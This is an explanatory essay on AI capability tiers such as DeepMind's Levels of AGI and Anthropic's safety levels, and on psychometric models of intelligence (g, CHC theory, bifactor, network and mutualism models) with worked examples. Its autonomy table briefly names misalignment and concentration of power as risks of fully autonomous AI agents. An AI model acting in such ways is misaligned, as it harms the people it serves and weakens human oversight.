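# What psychometric models of intelligence imply for tiered AI capability frameworks

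## What AI capability tiers are and what they borrow from intelligence testing

An AI capability tier, or level, is a named band for AI systems with similar abilities. Researchers, companies and regulators use tiers to describe progress, compare systems, and decide when a developer must take extra care. Many tiers refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Several borrow from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and produced the IQ test. Their designers grade a machine by the percentage of people it outperforms, split its ability into parts such as memory and reasoning, or add those parts up into one score.

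When someone announces that a system has reached a level, its abilities may have jumped at that threshold. Alternatively, its abilities may have grown smoothly while its effects on the economy or on security changed sharply. Or nothing may have changed except the label and whatever people had attached to it.

A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the company's view that AGI may have arrived with the model or become imminent. Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind who helped coin the term, disagreed. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, Legg granted that such models do impressive things but doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition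 of AGI. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of the idea, told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point."

### Describing, scoring and triggering

Some schemes only describe what AI systems can do and do not require anyone to act when a system reaches a higher level. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which has six performance levels.

Other schemes produce a score and specify what score would count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* sets the target at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, under that definition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27 percent and GPT-5 scores 57 percent.

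Some tiers are thresholds that trigger duties. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, inspired by the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. For each "AI Safety Level" the policy identifies dangerous capabilities and the containment or deployment measures that must accompany them.

A wrong descriptive level misleads readers. A wrong trigger is more serious, because it can leave a dangerous system without safeguards or halt useful work for no reason. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar distinction between definitions that describe or measure and thresholds that "gate deployment or contractual rights by fiat". In practice, a definition can become a threshold, since anyone can write a descriptive term into a contract or a law. If that term is AGI,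 whoever sets its working definition also determines when the consequences begin.

That moment can depend heavily on the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those based on a scale of capability levels, a psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under definitions based on economic value without evidence about jobs. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows that two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about its level.

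### The Levels of AGI framework

The DeepMind framework dates from November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle begins "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should:

- concern what a system can do, whatever the mechanism;
- cover both how well and how widely it performs;
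- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones;
- count what the system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- rest on tasks that people value in real life;
- mark stages along a path, not a single finish line.

The model for the last principle was the scale of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International maintains for cars.

The framework classifies AI systems by both performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly bounded set, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks.

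| Level | Human standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; leading language models on some tasks | None yet |
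| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The game players Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues place the chatbots of 2023 in two cells, which makes the chatbots' rating easy to misreport. As of September 2023, they judged the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depends on getting facts right. The overall rating was therefore Level 1, "Emerging AGI", and the Competent entry covers only the narrow set of tasks. The September 2025 version of the paper renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"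 but leaves these placements unchanged, so they should not be read as ratings of current models.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same company, uses "AGI" to mean roughly the Competent AGI of the 2023 table. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". Legg, who worked on both papers, gives even odds of a "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网.

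The framework's levels accommodate different definitions of AGI, and much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is about which level should count as AGI. In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the framework, Morris (2024) guessed that 100 experts would give 100 related but different definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, and their definition corresponds to Level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which Morris and colleagues match to Level 4.

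The paper does not contain a test. A general rating requires a system to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They also don't set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they suspect it is very high and probably below 100 percent. The placements in the table are informed judgments, which they call approximate. Even narrow ratings can be uncertain. The team rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but added that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write prompts that get the best out of it.

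The percentiles also depend on who is in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues refer to the median human. These standards can differ greatly. On translation from Polish, the median adult worldwide scores close to zero, while the median skilled adult can translate competently. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another DeepMind paper, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Under these three standards, the same answers could place a system at three different percentiles.

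#### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate a system's capability separately from the autonomy people give it. Their autonomy scale runs from no AI at all to full autonomy. The third column below gives the capability level at which they expected each level of autonomy to become likely.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that makes it likely | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
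| 0, No AI | A human does everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1, Tool | A human controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2, Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
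| 4, Expert | AI drives the work; a human guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5, Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Greater capability makes more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them. A developer could build an AGI and let it act only as a consultant. Risk therefore depends on both the capability level and the arrangement chosen, and the capability level alone is a weak indicator of it.

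The expected order has not held up especially well. The 2023 paper listed autonomous personal assistants as still out of reach and tied them to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. Genewein and colleagues think the Competent level still lies ahead, yet they cite AI work from 2026 that includes moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. The 2023 paper did note that uneven ability may unlock more autonomy on tasks where a system is strong, but that exception now covers a good deal of valuable work.

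#### A continuous quantity with lines drawn across it

None of this implies that ability comes in steps. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, describe the framework as treating intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct". Genewein and colleagues reason from a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose and gives simpler tasks more weight. Because this score is continuous, they see no need to say exactly where AGI begins. They also doubt that AGI will bring a single large step change in society, and think a series of changes may be a better description. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes that progress is locally continuous, with no large jumps from one model to the next.

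The cutoffs between tiers are conventional. Suppose human scores on some test follow a bell curve on the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles then fall at about 100, 119 and 135. A machine that moves from the 49th percentile to the 51st gains less than one point and becomes Competent, but it can then gain another 18 points and stay in that tier. The cutoff for Superhuman has no fixed place on the curve, because it depends on the best person tested.

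Percentiles are also limited because they record people's order but not the distances between them. If human ability on some task had a gap in the middle, with nobody between a low group and a high one, the people on either side of the gap would still have adjacent percentiles. A scheme that uses only percentiles therefore can't create a break in ability or reveal an existing one.

### From correlated tests to a general factor

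The other psychometric ideas in these schemes start from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman built a theory on this pattern in 1904. The table below shows correlations between four tests, using invented figures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that scores rise and fall together perfectly. A negative correlation, absent here, would mean that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

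| | Vocabulary | Pattern puzzles | Arithmetic | Recalling digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 1 | 0.30 |
| Recalling digits | | | | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a **positive manifold**. This is a little surprising, because one might expect people who spend their time on words to be worse with numbers.

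The pattern could arise because all four tests partly reflect something that no test measures directly. This is a **latent variable**, which an analyst infers from the pattern of scores. Factor analysis is the statistical method for doing so, and it gives each test a **factor loading**, the correlation between that test and the latent variable. Four loadings, 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for pattern puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digits, reproduce all six correlations in the table, since multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and pattern puzzles). A single latent variable that summarizes what all the tests in a battery share is called a **general factor**, or *g*.

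Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. In this example, the share is 64 percent for vocabulary, 25 percent for digits, and about 44 percent on average. In real human test batteries, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent, so someone can still be much better at one thing than another.

The general factor describes differences between people. It does not show that each person has a single underlying mental ability, and its size depends on which tests the analyst includes. It also gives no information about levels of ability, because the same table of correlations could come from a group whose abilities vary smoothly or from one that falls into two distinct clusters.

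### Hierarchies, networks and CHC theory

Psychologists explain the positive manifold in more than one way. In a hierarchical model, narrow abilities group into broad ones, and the broad ones share a general factor at the top. In a network model, abilities can correlate without a common cause because they influence one another directly. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary.

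The most widely used hierarchical classification is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three layers. The bottom layer holds dozens of narrow abilities, such as inferring a rule from examples, knowing the meanings of words, remembering a string of digits for a short time, or mentally rotating a shape. The middle layer groups these into fewer broad abilities. Inferring rules belongs to fluid reasoning, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. Knowing words belongs to comprehension-knowledge, which a person builds up through education and experience. Other broad abilities include working memory, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The top layer is the general factor. A psychologist can therefore report one overall score, a profile of broad abilities, or a result on a single narrow skill,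 and these may give quite different impressions of the same person.

AI researchers have borrowed different parts of intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues draw more widely on psychology and neuroscience to list ten "faculties": perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose giving people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions and plotting where the machine falls in the human distribution for each faculty. They also write that the faculties "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another", which is closer to a network model than to a hierarchy with *g* at the top. Morris and colleagues borrow the percentiles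 but are wary of the tests, warning that many human measures may not be valid for computers and need to be checked first.

"Levels of AGI" bases its tiers on the levels of driving automation, and Anthropic bases its levels on those used in biosafety. Intelligence testing offers little basis for dividing ability into tiers, because an IQ test yields a score on a continuous scale. Labels such as "gifted" at 130 are conventions that schools and psychologists adopted because they needed a cutoff.

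### Three separate questions

Anyone who claims there is a break at the boundary between two tiers has to specify what changes abruptly. Morris and colleagues suggest that progress may speed up once systems can learn new skills, which would be a break in the rate of progress. They also suggest that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change, which would be a break in consequences. Both could happen while ability itself rises smoothly, and each requires different evidence.

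The structure of human intelligence may not hold for AI systems. The correlations behind *g* and CHC theory come from people, who share a biology and a broadly similar childhood. AI systems have neither, and a test may measure something else when an AI system takes it. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, its score reflects how well it searches. Even a perfect match with the human structure would not establish that tiers are real, since the human structure has no tiers.

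A capability level can usefully trigger a duty even if it doesn't mark a natural break in ability. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is useful because risk rises with drinking and the police need a number they can enforce, even though drivers' reactions do not suddenly fail at that limit. But a trigger does need a dependable link to the harm in question, and an overall level may not supply one. Morris and colleagues point out that a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. Such a system could still have a general rating of Level 1.

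## Choosing a model of ability: the human evidence for hierarchies and networks

A framework that gives an AI system one overall level treats many results as signs of a single quantity. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether that is right even for people. They agree that a general factor, *g*, summarizes much of the positive manifold (the positive correlations among scores on different cognitive tests), but they disagree about whether *g* also causes those correlations. The answer affects what a designer can infer from a total score, such as whether a high total is evidence about an untested ability, or whether improving one ability will improve the others.

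### Higher-order and bifactor models

One factor was enough to reproduce the invented four-test table above, but it rarely fits a full battery, because tests with similar content correlate more strongly with one another than a single factor allows. The **higher-order model** adds a layer to deal with this. Each test depends on a broad ability, and each broad ability depends on *g*:

test score = λ × broad ability + e

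broad ability = γ × *g* + u

The loading λ (lambda) is the strength of the link between the test and its broad ability, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the link between the broad ability and *g*. The term e covers whatever is peculiar to the test, including measurement error, while u is the part of the broad ability that is independent of *g*. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

test score = λγ × *g* + λ × u + e

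Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9 on verbal ability, and verbal ability has a loading of 0.8 on *g*. The test's loading on *g* is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of 0.72 is about 0.52, so *g* accounts for 52 percent of the variation in vocabulary scores. The part of verbal ability that is independent of *g* accounts for 29 percent, and the test's own peculiarities account for the other 19 percent.

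The **bifactor model** has no middle layer. Each test depends directly on *g* and on a group factor S, such as "verbal", that is independent of *g*:

test score = a × *g* + b × S + e

The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model. It requires every test in a group to have the same ratio between its loading on *g* and its loading on the independent part of the broad ability, because *g* affects those tests only through the broad ability. In the example, vocabulary has loadings of 0.72 and 0.54, a ratio of 4 to 3. A weaker verbal test with λ = 0.7 would have loadings of 0.56 and 0.42, which is the same ratio. The bifactor model lets each test have its own ratio, so it always fits at least as well. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why do bi-factor models outperform higher-order g factor models?*, cite a review in which the bifactor model outperformed the higher-order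 model in more than 90 percent of direct comparisons.

The bifactor model's group factors are harder to interpret, though. In a higher-order model, verbal ability includes the contribution of *g*, whereas the verbal factor in a bifactor model is what remains after removing *g*. A person with excellent verbal ability can therefore score low on that factor if their general ability is higher still. Once the ratios vary freely, it is unclear whether the remainder corresponds to any ability. Kan and colleagues therefore see the bifactor model as a way of splitting up the variation in scores, and the higher-order model as expressing the theory of *g*.

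As *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* points out, *g* is the main influence on test performance in both bifactor and hierarchical models if an analyst reads them causally. It acts on the tests directly in a bifactor model and through the broad abilities in a hierarchical one.

### Correlations without a common cause

A factor can be *reflective*, meaning a common cause of the measures, or *formative*, meaning a summary of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If several mediocre thermometers hang in different places, their readings correlate because temperature drives them all, so their common factor is reflective. An economic index also summarizes many correlated figures, but it is formative because it does not make any company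 prosper. Several theories explain the positive manifold while treating *g* as an index.

The oldest explanation of the positive manifold that doesn't rely on a general factor is sampling theory, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. In this theory, every test draws on many elementary mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose the processes are independent and equally important, and each of two tests uses 40. If they share 20, their scores will correlate at 20/40, or 0.5, even though no single process is general. On this view, the positive manifold is largely an artifact of measurement and would vanish if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one process.

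Critics have pointed to findings that fit the sampling account poorly. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are obviously similar tasks, yet scores on them often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues report these objections but doubt that the findings are robust. They also think sampling must be at least partly right, since a test of exactly one thing seems impossible to make.

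Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised the idea in 2016 as **process overlap theory**. The theory separates general processes, mostly the "executive" ones that control thought, from processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) explains that the overlap arises because tests with different content use many of the same executive processes. In this theory, *g* is an index of the combined effect of several causes, some more general than others.

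**Mutualism**, which Han van der Maas and colleagues introduced in 2006, does not require tests to share anything. Abilities correlate because they help one another grow. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j/K_i

x_i is a person's current level of ability i, and dx_i/dt is how fast it is changing. The constant a_i sets the speed of growth. K_i, which depends on genes and environment, is the limit the ability would reach on its own. The first term produces an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and flattens near K_i. The second term adds the growth due to every other ability j, where M_ij is how strongly j boosts i.

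### A worked example with two abilities

Take two abilities, say vocabulary and reasoning, with K = 1 for both and M = 0.2 in each direction. Growth stops when dx_i/dt is zero. Dividing out a_i and x_i and rearranging leaves a simple rule:

x_1 = K_1 + 0.2 x_2

x_2 = K_2 + 0.2 x_1

With both limits at 1, each ability settles at 1.25, a quarter higher than it would alone, since 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.25.

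Raising only the limit on vocabulary, K_1, to 1.5 makes vocabulary settle at about 1.77 and reasoning at about 1.35. Reasoning improves by 0.10 although its own limit did not change. This cannot happen in a factor model, because a gain specific to one ability enters through u or e and leaves the other broad abilities unchanged. Only a change in *g* would raise them all.

Under the same rule, two abilities correlate even if their limits, K_1 and K_2, vary independently from person to person. If the limits vary by similar amounts, the levels people finally reach correlate at about 0.38, because a high limit on one ability also gives some benefit in the other. With more abilities, weaker links are enough. If fifteen abilities all help one another with a strength of only 0.05, every pair correlates at about 0.43, which is in the range of real test batteries.

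The final levels depend only on K and M. Temporarily raising vocabulary without changing its limit has no lasting effect in this model, because both abilities return to 1.25. A gain in vocabulary spreads permanently to the other ability only if vocabulary's limit rises.

If abilities become correlated by helping one another, as mutualism proposes, the positive manifold should strengthen during childhood. The main objection to mutualism is that the psychologist Gilles Gignac found *g* to be fairly stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed the premises of Gignac's argument. Van der Maas and colleagues also allow that mutualism, overlapping tests and a few especially influential abilities, such as working memory, may all contribute to the manifold.

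### How researchers estimate a network

In a psychometric network, each test is a node, and two tests are linked if they still correlate after controlling for all the others. This remaining association is called the **partial correlation**. To find it for vocabulary and arithmetic, one predicts each from the rest of the battery and correlates the prediction errors. Software computes every partial correlation at once by inverting the table of ordinary correlations.

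In the invented four-test example, the correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and pattern puzzles shrinks to a partial correlation of 0.40, and the 0.30 between arithmetic and recalling digits shrinks to 0.10. None of the six correlations falls to zero, even though a single factor generated them all. A link in a network therefore does not prove that one ability influences another. The links also have no direction, so they cannot show whether vocabulary helps arithmetic or the reverse.

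A network with every possible link reproduces any table of correlations perfectly, which makes it useless as a test, so the analyst prunes it. One method deletes each partial correlation that is not significantly different from zero. With 1,800 people and a significance level of 1 percent, that removes values below about 0.06. Another method, the graphical lasso, applies a penalty during estimation that sets small values to exactly zero. The analyst then compares the full set of correlations implied by the pruned network with the observed ones. The three kinds of model imply correlations as follows, where Σ is the table of correlations or covariances and I is the identity matrix.

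| Model | Implied table | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model | Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ | Λ: loadings; Φ: relations among factors; Θ: variation peculiar to each test |
| Psychometric network | Σ = Δ(I − Ω)⁻¹Δ | Ω: partial correlations, with zeros for deleted links; Δ: scaling |
| Mutualism | Σ = (I − M)⁻¹Ψ((I − M)⁻¹)ᵀ | M: strengths of mutual help; Ψ: variation in the limits K |

### Comparing the models on human test scores

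Most comparisons use the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a battery of 15 subtests. Researchers judge each model with several statistics, and lower values are better for all of them. Chi-square (χ²) measures the gap between the correlations the model implies and those observed. It is interpreted relative to the model's degrees of freedom (df), which fall as the model gains adjustable parameters. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered good. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) add a penalty for every parameter, because extra flexibility alone can improve a model's fit.

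*Extending psychometric network analysis* (Kan, van der Maas and Levine, 2019) compared a higher-order *g* model with a pruned network on the American standardization sample of 1,800 people aged 16 to 89. The network fitted far better, with an RMSEA of 0.02 against 0.07. It had 64 adjustable parameters to the *g* model's 34, but its BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, was still much lower, at 610 against 1,177.

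To check whether flexibility explained the result, the team generated thousands of artificial samples from each model and refitted the candidates. When a higher-order *g* model had produced the data, that model had the best BIC 99.8 percent of the time, and the network never had the best AIC or BIC. This is good evidence that a network does not automatically score best.

Their two other datasets provide less evidence. One contains 301 schoolchildren's scores on nine tests. The team extracted a network from half the children and fitted it to the other half, where it did better than the *g* model (RMSEA 0.08 against 0.12). In the first half, however, BIC was marginally better for the *g* model, 3,912 against 3,913. The other dataset came from a telephone test of 3,779 American adults. A network from the youngest group fitted the older groups well, although the strengths of its links changed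 with age. The team compared this network with a model that had two correlated factors and no *g*, so the result has little bearing on *g*.

Schmank and colleagues repeated the WAIS-IV comparison with 1,112 Hungarians aged 12 to 90. Their network had an RMSEA of 0.02, and their higher-order model had an RMSEA of 0.06. They warned readers not to compare the two figures directly, because they had specified the factor model in advance but had found the network by searching the same data they used to assess it. The network was also fairly dense, with 72 of the 105 possible links.

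#### The dispute about correlation matrices

In *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices*, Dennis McFarland (2020) raised a more basic objection. McFarland believed that these studies had tested networks against partial correlations and factor models against ordinary ones, so the two kinds of model were not explaining the same data. McFarland fitted both kinds of model to both sets of correlations, using data from 1,000 Americans aged 20 to 54. The network fit the partial correlations much better, with a χ² of 60 against 478 for the hierarchical model, but it fit the ordinary correlations worse, with a χ² of 1,080 against 484. McFarland argued that the ordinary correlations are the right target, because partial correlations leave out most of what the tests have in common.

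*How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* (Kan, de Jonge and colleagues, 2020) is a reply that McFarland encouraged shortly before his death. It agrees that both models must be tested against the same data, but shows that this was already standard practice. A network's parameters are partial correlations, while a factor model's are loadings. For both models, the software calculates the ordinary correlations that the parameters imply and compares them with the observed ones. McFarland's software could not convert the network's partial correlations and treated them as ordinary ones, which misrepresented the network and made its poor fit meaningless. The reply is convincing on this technical point.

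The reply also reported a fairer test, in which the team fitted the pattern of links from the American sample to the Hungarian sample, re-estimating only the strengths of the links. The table below shows this result alongside the earlier ones. AIC values are comparable only within a single study.

| Study and data | Model | χ² (df) | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, 2019: United States, 1,800 people | Higher-order *g* | 922.6 (101) | 0.07 | 990.6 |
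| | Network from the same data | 129.9 (71) | 0.02 | 257.9 |
| Schmank and colleagues, 2019: Hungary, 1,112 people | Higher-order *g* | 389.2 (85) | 0.06 | 459.2 |
| | Network from the same data | 50.5 (33) | 0.02 | 224.5 |
| Kan and colleagues, 2020: Hungary, 1,112 people | Higher-order *g* | 376.6 (84) | 0.056 | 37,061 |
| | Bifactor | 263.4 (75) | 0.048 | 36,966 |
| | Network from the US data | 130.0 (52) | 0.037 | 36,849 |

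The network's RMSEA on Hungarian data rises from 0.02 to 0.037 when its links come from American data, so some of its earlier advantage came from searching the same data it was tested on. It still fits better than the factor models, but the comparison slightly favors the network because its links came from a search of the American data, while the factor models followed the test manual. A factor model adjusted on the American data in the same way, by letting some subtests depend on two broad abilities, might have closed part of the gap.

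#### The 2024 simulation

Kan and colleagues (2024) asked why bifactor models so regularly fit better than higher-order ones. The bifactor model might be true, the fit statistics might be biased in its favor, or a network might underlie the scores. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets from each of three models (bifactor, higher-order and network), using realistic values from the German WAIS-IV. Each dataset had 1,425 people. They then fitted all three models to every dataset.

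They found no bias in AIC or BIC. When the higher-order model was true, BIC always preferred it to the bifactor model, and AIC chose wrongly in only 3.3 percent of cases. Statistics such as RMSEA, which describe how well a single model fits, were misleading when the team used them to choose between models. When a network was true, the bifactor model beat the higher-order model every time. Repeated wins for the bifactor model are therefore what we would expect to see if neither factor model were correct.

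Kan and colleagues judge the network explanation the most plausible of the three because a true bifactor model should fit almost perfectly, whereas in published WAIS studies its RMSEA ranges from 0.035 to 0.063. But the networks don't meet that standard either. The χ² test, which should reject a true model only about one time in twenty, also rejected the network in both the American and the Hungarian data. The networks still fit the data better than the factor models do. In the simulation the true model was always among the candidates, but with real test scores it probably isn't.

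### Why good fit leaves the cause open

Even a perfect fit would not show what produces the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model with equal strengths and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same table of correlations. The problem remains when the values are unequal, as Kan and colleagues (2019) show with Spearman's original results for six school subjects, including classics, mathematics and music. A single factor with loadings between 0.65 and 0.96 predicts the same correlations as a network of mutual influences with strengths between 0.07 and 0.28. Testing more people on the same day could never separate the two explanations.

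Researchers can also read the same network as support for different theories. The team behind the American study read its result as support for mutualism, while Schmank and colleagues read theirs as support for process overlap. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, distinguish network analysis, which detects patterns in data, from network theory, which explains them. They describe another theory, "wired intelligence", in which the nodes are facts and procedures that a person has or has not mastered. This theory also produces a positive manifold.

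The technical reply does not answer McFarland's conceptual objection. The nodes in these networks are test scores, and it is hard to believe that someone's score for repeating digits directly causes their arithmetic score. If anything has an effect, it is the ability behind the score. A network of abilities is quite possible, but each ability would then be a latent variable, which brings back part of the factor model.

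Some researchers think both kinds of general factor exist. In CHC models, fluid reasoning is the broad ability most closely tied to *g*, and is sometimes indistinguishable from it, yet the individual tests with the highest *g* loadings are those of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. To explain this, *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a causal *g* linked with reasoning and a second *g*, linked with knowledge, that is only a summary. The paper supports this with a network analysis and a meta-analysis of four genetic datasets. This is one possible reading of the pattern, and the meaning of *g* remains unsettled.

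### Evidence from development, training and brain injury

The theories make different predictions about change, so the most informative studies follow people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on matrix reasoning, a kind of pattern puzzle. They retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. For each ability they modeled the change in score as follows:

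change in ability 1 = β × earlier score on ability 1 + γ × earlier score on ability 2

In this equation, γ measures coupling, the effect of one ability on the later growth of the other. Mutualism predicts positive coupling in both directions. Raymond Cattell's earlier investment theory holds that people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so it predicts coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary. In a simple *g* theory, neither ability affects the other.

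The mutualism model fitted almost perfectly (χ² of 0.13 with 2 degrees of freedom), while the *g* model had a χ² of 30.1 and the investment model 26.3, both with 3 degrees of freedom. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardized effect of 0.20), and better reasoners gained more vocabulary (0.14). These modest effects account for about 4 and 2 percent of the differences in growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, this time with three rounds of testing. It also used simulations to check that such data could have favored a rival model if one had been true.

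This is stronger evidence for mutual influence than any comparison of fit on a single round of tests. But two tests are a very narrow basis for estimating *g*, and the data are observational. A third influence, such as more demanding schooling for children who seem bright, could produce coupling without either ability directly affecting the other. Kievit and colleagues (2017) found that growth in the two abilities remained correlated even after accounting for coupling, which is compatible with other, unmeasured causes. They think mutualism and early general differences most likely operate together.

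Training experiments could settle more, because the experimenter decides which ability to change. If *g* is the only thing that abilities share, training one specific ability should not change the others, whereas mutualism predicts that a lasting improvement will spread. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between abilities is often weak and mostly confined to closely related ones. This is weaker evidence for the factor model than it first appears, because mutualism does not require much transfer. In the example with fifteen abilities, a lasting gain in one raises each of the others by only a seventh as much, even though every pair correlates at 0.43. A small training study could easily miss an effect of that size, and a short course might not change the underlying limit. Weak transfer therefore rules out strong mutual influence but not the weak influence that mutualism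 requires.

Brain injuries offer another way to test these models. Critics of sampling theory have argued that damage to shared processes should lower performance on all kinds of tasks, whereas some patients lose one specific ability. But according to *Cognition disconnected*, a study of general ability in patients with brain lesions, maps of the damage behind supposedly separate abilities often overlap substantially. One possible explanation is that a general system contributes to all the tasks.

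Attempts to locate such a system have produced different answers. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* describes one study that linked *g* to the left frontal pole and another that linked it to deeper connections near the left temporo-parietal junction. Much of the older work relied on veterans with penetrating head wounds, and some used tests that do not really measure fluid intelligence. Lesion evidence does not yet favor one theory. A higher-order model allows for specific losses, because each broad ability has a part independent of *g*, and general losses would be expected if many tests share a damaged process.

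### What each model licenses

A factor model makes *g* a continuous scale with no built-in levels, so a designer who adopts it still has to decide where to put the boundaries. The model does let the designer infer untested abilities from tested ones, since *g* contributes to them all, but the inference is imprecise. For example, if scores on the vocabulary test with a loading of 0.72 were put on the IQ scale, even someone who knew a person's *g* exactly would typically be wrong about the vocabulary score by around 10 points.

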